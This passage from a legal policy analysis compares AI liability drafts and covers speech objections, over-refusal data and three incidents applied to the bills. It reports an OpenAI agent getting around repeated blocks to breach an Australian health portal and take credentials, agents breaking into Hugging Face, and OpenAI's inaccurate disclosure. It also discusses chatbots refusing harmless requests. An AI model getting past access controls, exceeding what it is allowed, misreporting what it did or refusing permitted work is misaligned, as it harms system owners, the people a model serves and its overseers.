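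Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. The same paper reviews two earlier studies that linked greater liability to more innovation on average. One found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. The other found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, found no slowdown in firms' patenting after lawsuits over medical devices, and some evidence that the lawsuits led firms to develop safer devices.

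#### How far the study applies to AI

The 2019 paper names AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many small businesses that could not pay for a large accident. Suppose the developer earns $1 million a year from start-ups that use its model to design drugs, and expects those customers to cost it $5 million a year in lawsuits. It would be better off dropping them, even if their discoveries would be worth $100 million to patients.

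DuPont, however, sold a plastic and had no part in designing the implant, whereas a frontier developer designs and tests its model and chooses the safeguards. The 1998 exemption would not protect a supplier that designed the implant. Its closest equivalent in AI would protect companies that sell chips or rent computing power to developers. On this evidence, SB 1047's duties for computing providers look harder to justify than its duty of care for developers.

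Who can sue also matters. DuPont's losses in the implant case came from defending claims by hundreds of people, not from paying damages. Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could have sued for breach of the new duty, so the bill would not have created a similar wave of litigation, though people could still have sued under the common law. The AI LEAD Act, which lets individuals sue over harm of any size, is much closer to the implant case. A procedure for dismissing weak claims early could reduce the danger of mass litigation, provided victims first had access to the developer's basic safety records.

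The study also does not show that society would have been better off without the lawsuits. It estimates that the lost implants cost patients and producers at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not fully account for the injuries that unsafe implants would have caused. A modest loss of useful products could be justified if it prevented a harm as large as an epidemic.

### Foreign competition

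Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with American ones, and that this made it the worst time to impose new burdens. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would help other countries dominate AI without following California's rules.

How much a duty of care would slow American developers depends on the precautions it requires. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million for a model with a $300 million training run, they add about 3% to the cost of the run. A six-month delay would be far more damaging, and a court deciding whether to require one should consider the harm of falling behind a foreign rival. Some precautions also protect the American lead. A developer that stores its model's weights carelessly may let a foreign government steal them, and a duty of care would require it to guard them.

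American law can reach a foreign company that does business in the United States, but it can't easily stop people from downloading weights the company has published abroad, which is a harder problem for the duty's supporters. Lofgren and Eshoo also made this point about other states. This problem limits how much safety any national or state law can achieve, but it doesn't excuse carelessness by the companies the law can reach, which include most developers of the most capable models.

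Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition, so drafters of future bills should include it explicitly. Even then, companies could keep their products out of the state, as Meta had recently done in Europe with one of its models. A frontier developer would give up a great deal by leaving California's market, but a smaller state would have less bargaining power.

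### Leaving the matter to Congress

OpenAI (2024) mainly objected that regulation should be left to the federal government. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the knowledge to manage them, and that states trying to build their own expertise would compete for the same few specialists. Lofgren and Eshoo, who had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, agreed that this time the state should defer to Congress.

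Wiener answered that, apart from a law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Anthropic said that federal law might be better in theory but that it doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. OpenAI's letter had also cited President Biden's executive order as evidence of federal progress, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

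Andreessen Horowitz also made a constitutional argument. Under a doctrine that judges derive from the Constitution's commerce clause, a state law may be invalid if its burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm described the bill's benefits to California as "essentially nil", which assumes the bill would prevent no catastrophes. A court that thought it might prevent even one would weigh the burdens and benefits very differently.

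Objections to state rules do not count against a federal duty of care. A company with no other objection should be willing to support the same duty if Congress proposes it.

### What the veto message rejected

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to SB 1047's criteria for which models to cover, and never mentioned reasonable care or liability. The criteria were the cost and amount of computing, regardless of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He argued that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small, specialised model that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

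Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that consequences for "bad actors" must be clear and enforceable. It is unclear whether he meant criminals who misuse models, careless developers, or both. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in national security risks and saying that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

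Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk environment, but this objection is weak for the harms the bill covered. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot that is not deployed in such an environment. A test based on deployment would cover a small model that screens loan applications and might miss the chatbot. Newsom's point that small models could also be dangerous is stronger, but covering them would have extended the bill to the start-ups that other opponents wanted to protect.

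Newsom's veto message may not contain all of his reasons. Earlier that month he had told a software conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) bases its principles on "an ethos of trust but verify".

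Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on companies' own precautions and public disclosure. His office said it would turn the voluntary safety commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, so that all companies faced the same rules. The state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

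SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold and takes no account of where a model is deployed. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, which the veto message had not criticised, so the message alone can't explain the difference between the two bills. More likely, companies and the governor minded the threshold much less once crossing it meant publishing documents and reporting incidents instead of facing possible liability for a catastrophe.

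SB 1047 would have made clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and would have linked their liability to the quality of their safety protocols. Anthropic had counted this among the bill's main benefits, but the change also removed it. Under SB 53, a victim still has to rely on the common law to argue that a company's framework was inadequate.

### How company positions have moved

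OpenAI has consistently called for federal rules but has changed its position on what they should contain. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that developers of advanced models should need a licence, as Wiener reminded Lofgren. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. By June 2026 it was proposing federal testing without a power to block models, and it had backed the Illinois liability shield.

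Anthropic opposed that shield, but its own position on federal powers shifted within weeks, from the weak draft bill of October 2026 to Amodei's much stricter outline in November. Legislators can therefore infer little from the two companies' support for federal rules about whether they would accept a duty of care. A better test is whether a company's proposal would let the state or a victim act against a developer that followed its own framework but omitted an obvious precaution.

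The disagreement has also moved into elections, and legislators who propose a duty of care can now expect AI industry money both for and against them. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

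## Civil-liberties objections about lawful speech

Civil-liberties groups worry more about chatbot users than the companies that fought SB 1047, which objected mainly to what it would cost them. These groups argue that if a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, developers will protect themselves by refusing many harmless questions too. Lawyers call it collateral censorship when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, not private companies, from restricting speech, so a user whose question goes unanswered can't sue the developer under it. The constitutional dispute is about the law that gave the developer a reason to refuse.

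### How liability could block lawful answers

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a year about household chemicals. The developer earns one cent per answer, or $10,000. Two of the answers contribute to poisonings that cost the victims $20,000 each. The other answers are worth an average of 50 cents each to users, or about $500,000 in total.

If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it ends up $30,000 better off by refusing the whole subject, because it gives up $10,000 in revenue and avoids $40,000 in damages. The public loses $500,000 worth of information. The developer would prefer to withhold only the two dangerous answers, but it doesn't know in advance which they are. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), points out that a newspaper can check every sentence before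 printing it. An AI developer can't check every answer in advance, so it might close off whole subjects. Refusing is also legally safer than answering, because American tort law generally doesn't require strangers to help one another.

The developer could instead use a crude filter that refuses the 60,000 questions with the most alarming words and prevents one of the two poisonings. Of the blocked questions, 59,999 would be harmless, but the developer would lose only $600 in revenue. Users would lose about $30,000 of benefit to avoid $20,000 of harm.

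Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer should not be liable for failing to block the subject. A court applying the Hand formula would count the $500,000 of lost information as part of the burden, provided it included benefits to users. But juries make mistakes, and even a successful defence costs money. The table shows how the developer's decision depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for, including its legal costs.

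| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Effect of refusing the whole subject | Effect of the crude filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $10,000 | Loses $600 |
| 10% | Loses $6,000 | Gains $1,400 |
| 25% | Breaks even | Gains $4,400 |
| 100% | Gains $30,000 | Gains $19,400 |

A duty of care gives a developer much less reason than strict liability does to block a subject entirely, but it can still make excessive filtering profitable.

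The example omits customers who leave because a chatbot refuses too much. If 125 people cancelled a $240 subscription, the lost revenue would offset the $30,000 gain from blocking the subject under strict liability. That is only one cancellation for every 8,000 blocked questions. Collateral censorship is therefore most likely on subjects that few paying customers care about, such as a rare illness or an unpopular political cause.

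### Which AI laws the critics oppose

At the start of 2025, FIRE opposed an early version of Texas's AI law that would have made developers liable for systems that might introduce a risk of discrimination. It predicted that developers would "handicap their models" to avoid any recommendation that someone might find discriminatory or merely offensive. FIRE also criticised California's chatbot law, SB 243, for targeting "rewarding" features without defining them, and said this would pressure developers to censor conversations. More generally, it argues that the person who breaks the law should be liable, not the maker of the tool.

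The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed the federal GUARD Act, arguing that it could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. That objection concerns privacy and access more than a duty of care. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) joined EFF in a court brief on chatbot speech but offered no opinion on whether the company in that case should win.

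Reason quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, suggesting that the law might treat a model and the user who prompts it as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. A developer that doesn't know whether it counts as an author has another reason to be cautious. In the same article, Jess Miers, who also writes on internet law, says it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. A duty of reasonable care, properly applied, would not make the company liable in that case either.

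The AI LEAD Act is the federal duty-of-care bill most exposed to the speech objection. Reason (2025) reports that its definition of harm includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A chatbot could cause either with words alone. The sponsors anticipated this problem and included a finding that the bill sets product-liability rules "without implicating expressive speech" (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). A finding explains a law's purpose, but this one doesn't require courts to dismiss any particular claim. CAFE, a legal commentary site, correctly argues that judges would still have to decide whether liability for a chatbot's output restricts speech. Sponsors who want to protect speech need to put the protection in the sections that create liability.

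Most of these objections concern discrimination, distress or children. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues more broadly that the government restricts the public's access to information whenever it "imposes vague duties" on an AI firm. That argument could also apply to a duty of care against catastrophes.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The best-known dispute over a duty of care and speech is about social media. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors, including depression, eating disorders, substance use and bullying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that a platform could not tell which posts an official might later blame for a listed harm. The platform might therefore see a forum where people describe recovering from depression as a risk, and closing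 it would be the safest response. EFF expects small platforms to suffer most because they can't afford to defend themselves.

KOSA's sponsors have tried to answer the objection. According to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, the May 2025 version was revised to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' protected speech. EFF replied that platforms would still restrict what users say, because the platform, not the user, would face the lawsuit. When the Senate took up the bill again in 2026, EFF repeated that disclaimers would not change its practical effect. EFF also objected that elected attorneys general would enforce the duty and could influence what teenagers read.

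The duty of care has divided Congress. In the previous Congress, the Senate passed a package containing the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3. In June 2026 the House passed its own child-safety bill, which critics faulted for lacking a duty of care, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Kids Online Safety Legislation Passes House* (2026). A Senate committee then approved KOSA unanimously in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it, according to Charles (2026), whose headline calls the bill censorship (*Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*).

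The civil-liberties argument against the Kids Online Safety Act applies only partly to AI developers. A platform can't rewrite a user's post about anorexia, so it has to leave the post up, hide it or delete it. A developer can train its model to discuss anorexia more carefully instead of refusing. However, a chatbot user may never learn that the model would once have given a fuller answer, while someone whose post disappears may notice and complain.

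### What courts have said about dangerous information

The Supreme Court recognised the danger of collateral censorship in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles court had convicted the bookseller Eleazar Smith under an ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book for sale, even if the seller didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, reasoning that a bookseller who risked prison for every book would stock only those he had inspected, and his burden "would become the public's burden". Barthold argues that the same logic protects people who want information from a chatbot.

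The analogy to Smith v. California is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a model writes, because no developer can inspect every answer. It is a weaker argument against a duty of care. The Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers even if they could not have known what a book contained, and the Supreme Court did not decide how much knowledge a valid law would have to require. A developer that tests its model, finds that it gives usable instructions for a pathogen and releases it anyway differs from Smith because it knew what its model could produce.

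*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is closer to a modern negligence claim. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, became so ill that they needed liver transplants, and sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that products liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, citing "the gentle tug of the First Amendment".

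Tone lists many cases that followed similar reasoning. Courts rejected claims that Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song had led to suicides. When a family sued over Netflix's series *13 Reasons Why*, they blamed the company's algorithm for targeting vulnerable children, but the court answered that "Without the content, there would be no claim." That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a lawsuit over a chatbot's wrong advice on mushrooms. A statute could create the duty that judges declined to recognise, but it would also be subject to the First Amendment.

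*Winter* does not rule out a duty of care for frontier developers. The opinion distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. The people hurt in *Winter* had also read the book, and Tone defends such rulings partly by arguing that readers can weigh an idea and reject it. The victims of a chemical attack would never have seen the chatbot's answer, so they could not have rejected it.

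Courts have sometimes allowed claims against publishers for harm done by their readers. One court let a negligence claim proceed against a magazine whose "gun for hire" advertisement led to a murder. Another allowed a claim over a detailed manual for contract killers after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it had intended to help murderers, which few AI developers would concede. Tone also argues that a developer has less reason to foresee a particular bombing than someone who publishes a guide to blowing up a particular building. But a developer can guard against requests for help with bombings without predicting a particular attack.

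#### *Garcia* and the question of whether output is speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. It compared its chatbots to video-game characters that players can talk to, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The case settled before she decided that question.

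Bambauer notes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that the judge also allowed the product claim only for defects in the app, not for the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would count as a design defect. The line between design and content is harder to draw for a model trained to be affectionate, since users experience that feature only through the model's words.

In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), EFF and CDT urged the judge to let a higher court consider the speech question immediately. They argued that developers express themselves when they choose training data, tell human raters which answers to prefer and write rules for the model's behaviour. They said users also express themselves through their prompts and have their own right to receive the answers. FIRE also filed a brief, arguing that the judge had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment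 to new media.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. This goes too far, because it would seem to let a government forbid chatbots to criticise it, which even supporters of AI safety laws say courts should not allow. The right to receive information is a better basis for protection, because it depends on what the output does for the reader rather than on whether the model meant anything by it.

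Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that much AI output is speech but that courts can still punish kinds of content the First Amendment doesn't protect. Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is the usual example. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a defamation lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI. The ruling gives little guidance on a new duty of care, since defamation law already limits what human speakers can say.

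A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University could matter more, because it would test the speech defence where the victim took no part in the conversation with the chatbot. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

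### Whether publishing weights is expression

Some critics of SB 1047 argued that a model's weights are themselves speech, so a law that discourages a developer from publishing them is censorship. They relied on lawsuits from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export controls on encryption software. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code could be protected expression, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

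Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about an early version of the bill, responds that model weights differ from source code, which programmers write for others to read. Training produces the weights, and nobody reads them. Experts need months to interpret even a small part of what they do. The article adds that the bill restricted weights because a model could do dangerous things, not because of any message.

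The EFF and CDT brief could support an argument that model weights are expressive, since a developer's editorial choices influence them. But a law can regulate something partly expressive if it targets what that thing does. Courts have applied intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on code that people use to evade copyright law. Under that test, the restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden speech more than necessary. A duty to test whether a model can help with weapons before publishing its weights would probably pass. A ban on all open-weight models would be much harder to defend, because it would also cover models that tests had shown to be harmless. Neither rule should stop researchers from publishing a paper about how a model works.

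### Evidence that companies remove too much

Copyright law provides the most direct evidence. A 1998 federal statute protects websites from damages for their users' infringements if they promptly remove material after a valid complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from about 108 million sent over six months, mostly to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work. Another 28% were of questionable validity for other reasons, such as that the use might have been lawful.

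Those figures cover what copyright owners asked for, not what companies removed. In a 2004 Dutch experiment, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on websites at ten internet providers. The group then complained under a false name that the text infringed copyright, and seven of the providers removed it. Ten providers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the experiment shows that some will remove lawful material without checking an obviously weak claim.

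A duty of care gives developers a weaker incentive to suppress lawful speech than copyright takedown rules give websites. A website keeps its legal protection only if it removes material after a complaint, whereas a developer doesn't breach a duty of care just because someone has complained about an answer.

The 2018 law known as FOSTA is a closer parallel because it exposed websites to new liability. It removed part of their Section 230 protection in sex-trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. Within days of its passage through Congress, Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements, saying that keeping them would endanger its other services. Most of the advertisements had nothing to do with trafficking, but they were free, so Craigslist lost little revenue by closing them, as would a developer that blocks a subject to avoid a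 few lawsuits. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, so a law can change what companies publish even if officials seldom enforce it.

The wider effects are harder to measure. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for a 2020 study, and about 72% reported greater financial instability after FOSTA. But the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The government had also seized Backpage, a major advertising site, just before the president signed the law, so the survey can't separate FOSTA's effect from the seizure's.

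#### Do chatbots already refuse too much?

Chatbots refuse some harmless requests, but the available measurements don't show that liability is the cause. In *OR-Bench*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Justin Cui and colleagues built a set of 80,000 requests that sounded dangerous but weren't, and used it to test 32 models. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (the rank correlation was nearly 0.9). This shows that developers faced a trade-off, but not why each struck the balance it did, because the researchers didn't compare companies with different legal risks.

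Better filters can improve that trade-off. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters designed mainly to block help with chemical and other weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for a later version.

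Even with an average refusal rate this low, some users could be refused much more often. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and received all of the refusals, one chemistry question in 20 would be refused. Anthropic built these filters without any statutory duty of care, so its own safety policy is at least as likely to explain them as fear of lawsuits. A better test of the collateral-censorship argument would compare refusals before and after a liability law took effect, both in the state that passed it and in other states. However, a developer that uses one model everywhere might change its answers in every state at once.

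### Testing the replies on a chemistry question

A nursing student might ask a chatbot how nerve agents stop people breathing and how doctors treat the victims. Medical textbooks contain the answer. A statute should let the developer provide it without fear of liability, while still requiring reasonable care to avoid helping someone make the agent.

Supporters of a duty of care can reply that a duty limited to catastrophic harm would affect very little speech. The student's answer explains an injury and gives no material help in producing a weapon, so the developer could give it safely. Tone's own example, a question about which chemicals to use to clean a bathroom, would fall outside the duty. Leading developers already refuse the most dangerous requests. The EFF and CDT brief quotes an OpenAI rule against giving "detailed, actionable steps" for making chemical weapons, so a duty covering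 the same requests would require little new censorship.

Even a narrow duty could restrict lawful speech on the few subjects it covers. If failing to block one dangerous request could cost a developer billions of dollars, it may block every question that mentions nerve agents, including a student's. Courts might also apply strict scrutiny, which is harder to satisfy than intermediate scrutiny, because the duty depends on what an answer contains. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Preventing mass deaths is clearly compelling, so the result would depend on how much harmless discussion of chemistry the duty discouraged.

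The speech objection is weakest when an AI agent itself does the damage. If an agent ordered chemicals with a stolen credit card, its developer could hardly defend the purchase as speech. Tone accepts that the First Amendment may offer less protection when liability targets what a system does instead of what it says, and leaves the case of OpenAI's escaped model to tort experts. Code that a user requests is harder to classify. An owner can use a program that scans a network for weaknesses to repair them, and a criminal can use it to exploit them, so the developer has to consider the context as well as the code.

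Another reply is that legislators can regulate a developer's procedures without dictating its model's answers. The law firm Akerman observes that Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish safety frameworks but does not prescribe what their models should say. A duty to test whether a model helps with nerve agents, keep records and secure the weights would similarly not dictate what the model tells the student.

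The distinction is useful but incomplete. If a court decides that a careful developer would have installed a stricter filter, it is in effect deciding that the model should answer fewer questions. Disclosure rules can also raise speech problems. FIRE notes that a federal court found a reporting requirement for social media platforms likely unconstitutional. That requirement concerned how platforms handled controversial speech, whereas a report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent is mostly factual. A procedural duty would protect the student better if it also required developers to measure how often their models refuse harmless questions. Developers would include questions like hers in their tests and fix any filter that blocked them.

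An explicit exemption for speech could also help, depending on its wording. KOSA's exemption concerns users' own speech, not a model's answer to a student's question. An exemption for all "protected speech" might cover that answer, but the developer couldn't be certain until a court ruled. A terrorist's supplier could also invoke it by arguing that technical instructions are lawful information. SB 53's exclusion of information already available in substantially similar form is more precise. It would protect a textbook explanation but not a new production method.

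A duty that also covers smaller injuries would apply to the bathroom question, so it needs a further limit. The drafter could exclude claims based only on general information that a user asked for and then relied on, which would preserve the rule in *Winter*. The exclusion should not cover an agent's own actions, or a chatbot that encourages a particular person to kill himself. A court could apply the exclusion at the start of a case and make a plaintiff who brought a plainly excluded claim pay the developer's legal costs. Otherwise the cost of a successful defense could still make the developer refuse to answer.

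## Four drafts applied to three incidents

Applying the drafts to the same facts makes their differences easier to see. The same victim would often get different results under SB 1047 as passed, the AI LEAD Act, the duty that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill.

We assume that each draft is in force and that the victims are in California. In all three incidents, the developer spent $200 million training its model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the model can cause catastrophic harm.

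### What happened in each incident

The grid attack is hypothetical. A developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger trains a copy on hacking techniques, using 10²³ operations that cost $30,000. The copy then carries out an attack that injures nobody but does $600 million of damage to a power company's equipment and blacks out part of the state for two days.

The breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website that publishes figures on public health spending, is a real incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that on 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for such figures was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, shortly after the same agent had failed to get non-public data from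 another health agency.

According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorised access happened "during internal training and evaluation". The company's statement, quoted at length in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), describes an experimental model that was not intended for release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, and Albanese knew of no harm to any individual.

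OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training runs, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which contradicts the company's later statement.

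The direct effects were limited, but Australia now plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). To apply the American drafts, suppose the portal belonged to a California state agency that spent $2 million on investigation and repairs.

The third incident resembles those alleged in several pending lawsuits. A 16-year-old kills himself after months of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, which sometimes encouraged him and never directed him toward help.

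### The results

Bold marks the points on which nobody has published a text or the answer is uncertain. The Senate rows rely on Rozen's account.

| Draft | Is the developer covered? | Does the harm count? | What must be proved? | Who can act? | What can they obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid attack** | | | | | |
| SB 1047 | Yes, but **uncertain** for the modified copy | Yes, above $500 million | Careless testing or safeguards, or release at unreasonable risk | Attorney general | Fine of up to $20 million, injunction, damages |
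| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes | Careless design or a defective product, and causation | Attorneys general and residents; power company **uncertain** | Damages, injunction; civil penalties for the US Attorney General |
| Senate duty | **No text** | **No text**, but probably | Developer shows "reasonable" steps, **undefined** | Commerce secretary | Proof of precautions, government tests |
| Strict-liability bill | Yes | Yes, because of the blackout | Causation and foreseeability, but not carelessness | Power company, residents, attorney general | Damages, injunction, uncapped penalty |
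| **Portal breach** | | | | | |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Not as critical harm, though it may support a fine | Careless preparation for training that created catastrophic risk | Attorney general | Injunction; fine **uncertain** |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes, as financial injury | Carelessness and, probably, a "manifestly unreasonable" design | Attorneys general; agency **uncertain** | Injunction, civil penalties; the agency's $2 million **uncertain** |
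| Senate duty | **No text** on internal models | **No text** | Developer shows "reasonable" steps, **undefined** | Commerce secretary | Proof of precautions; tests of an internal model **uncertain** |
| Strict-liability bill | Yes | No | No claim | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Suicide** | | | | | |
| SB 1047 | Yes | No | No claim under the bill | Nobody under the bill | Nothing under the bill |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes | Careless design, inadequate warnings or a defective product, and causation | Family, attorneys general | Damages, injunction, legal costs |
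| Senate duty | **No text** | **No text**, but probably not | **Uncertain** | Commerce secretary, if anyone | No reported compensation |
| Strict-liability bill | Yes | Only with at least 99 other deaths in 12 months | Causation in every death counted | Family and attorney general, once the count reaches 100 | Damages, injunction, penalty of up to $5 million per violation |

SB 1047 and the strict-liability bill leave other legal claims intact, so a victim with no remedy under them could still sue for negligence. The AI LEAD Act is the only one of the four that clearly helps the teenager's family. It would also apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the death occurred before then.

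### Is the attacker's copy still the developer's model?

According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a modified copy remains a derivative of the original unless the further training reaches the bill's computing threshold. The attacker used far less computing power than that, so the original developer would still be responsible for the copy.

The California Legislature's final text is narrower than that. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose further training used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The attacker spent $30,000, so, read literally, the text does not count the copy as a derivative, and the copy is also too small to be a new covered model. At $3 million per 10²⁵ operations, a run within the computing limit can cost at most $9 million, so no fine-tuned copy could meet the definition.

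A court would probably reject that reading, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modification. The attorney general would have two other arguments. A derivative includes a copy "combined with other software", and an attacker would probably connect the model to hacking tools. The original model may also have "materially enabled" the damage, since the copy's general programming skill came from the original.

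The attorney general would still have to prove carelessness. The best evidence might be that the developer never tried the same $30,000 training run itself. Under the Hand formula, that test would be worth its cost if it led to precautions that reduced the chance of a $600 million attack by more than one in 20,000. But the fine could not exceed $20 million, a thirtieth of the damage. The bill also let the attorney general recover "monetary damages" without specifying whose losses they would cover or who would receive the money, so the power company might need its own negligence claim.

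The grid attack does not reach the strict-liability bill's $1 billion floor for property damage. But the Future of Life Institute also counts "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" as catastrophic harm, with no minimum cost, so the two-day blackout would probably qualify. If spare equipment had prevented the blackout, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, even though the power company would have lost the same $600 million. The usual penalty limit of $5 million per violation also does not apply to harm to critical infrastructure. The bill leaves "significant" undefined, though whether the developer owes nothing or faces an unlimited penalty could depend on how that word is interpreted.

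Another problem with the clause that limits liability for open weights is that it applies to anyone who releases a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. It probably means "frontier AI model", which the bill does define. But a victim could argue that the clause doesn't protect the developer and that the general rule applies, with no limit on time or foreseeability.

### Does a duty apply during training?

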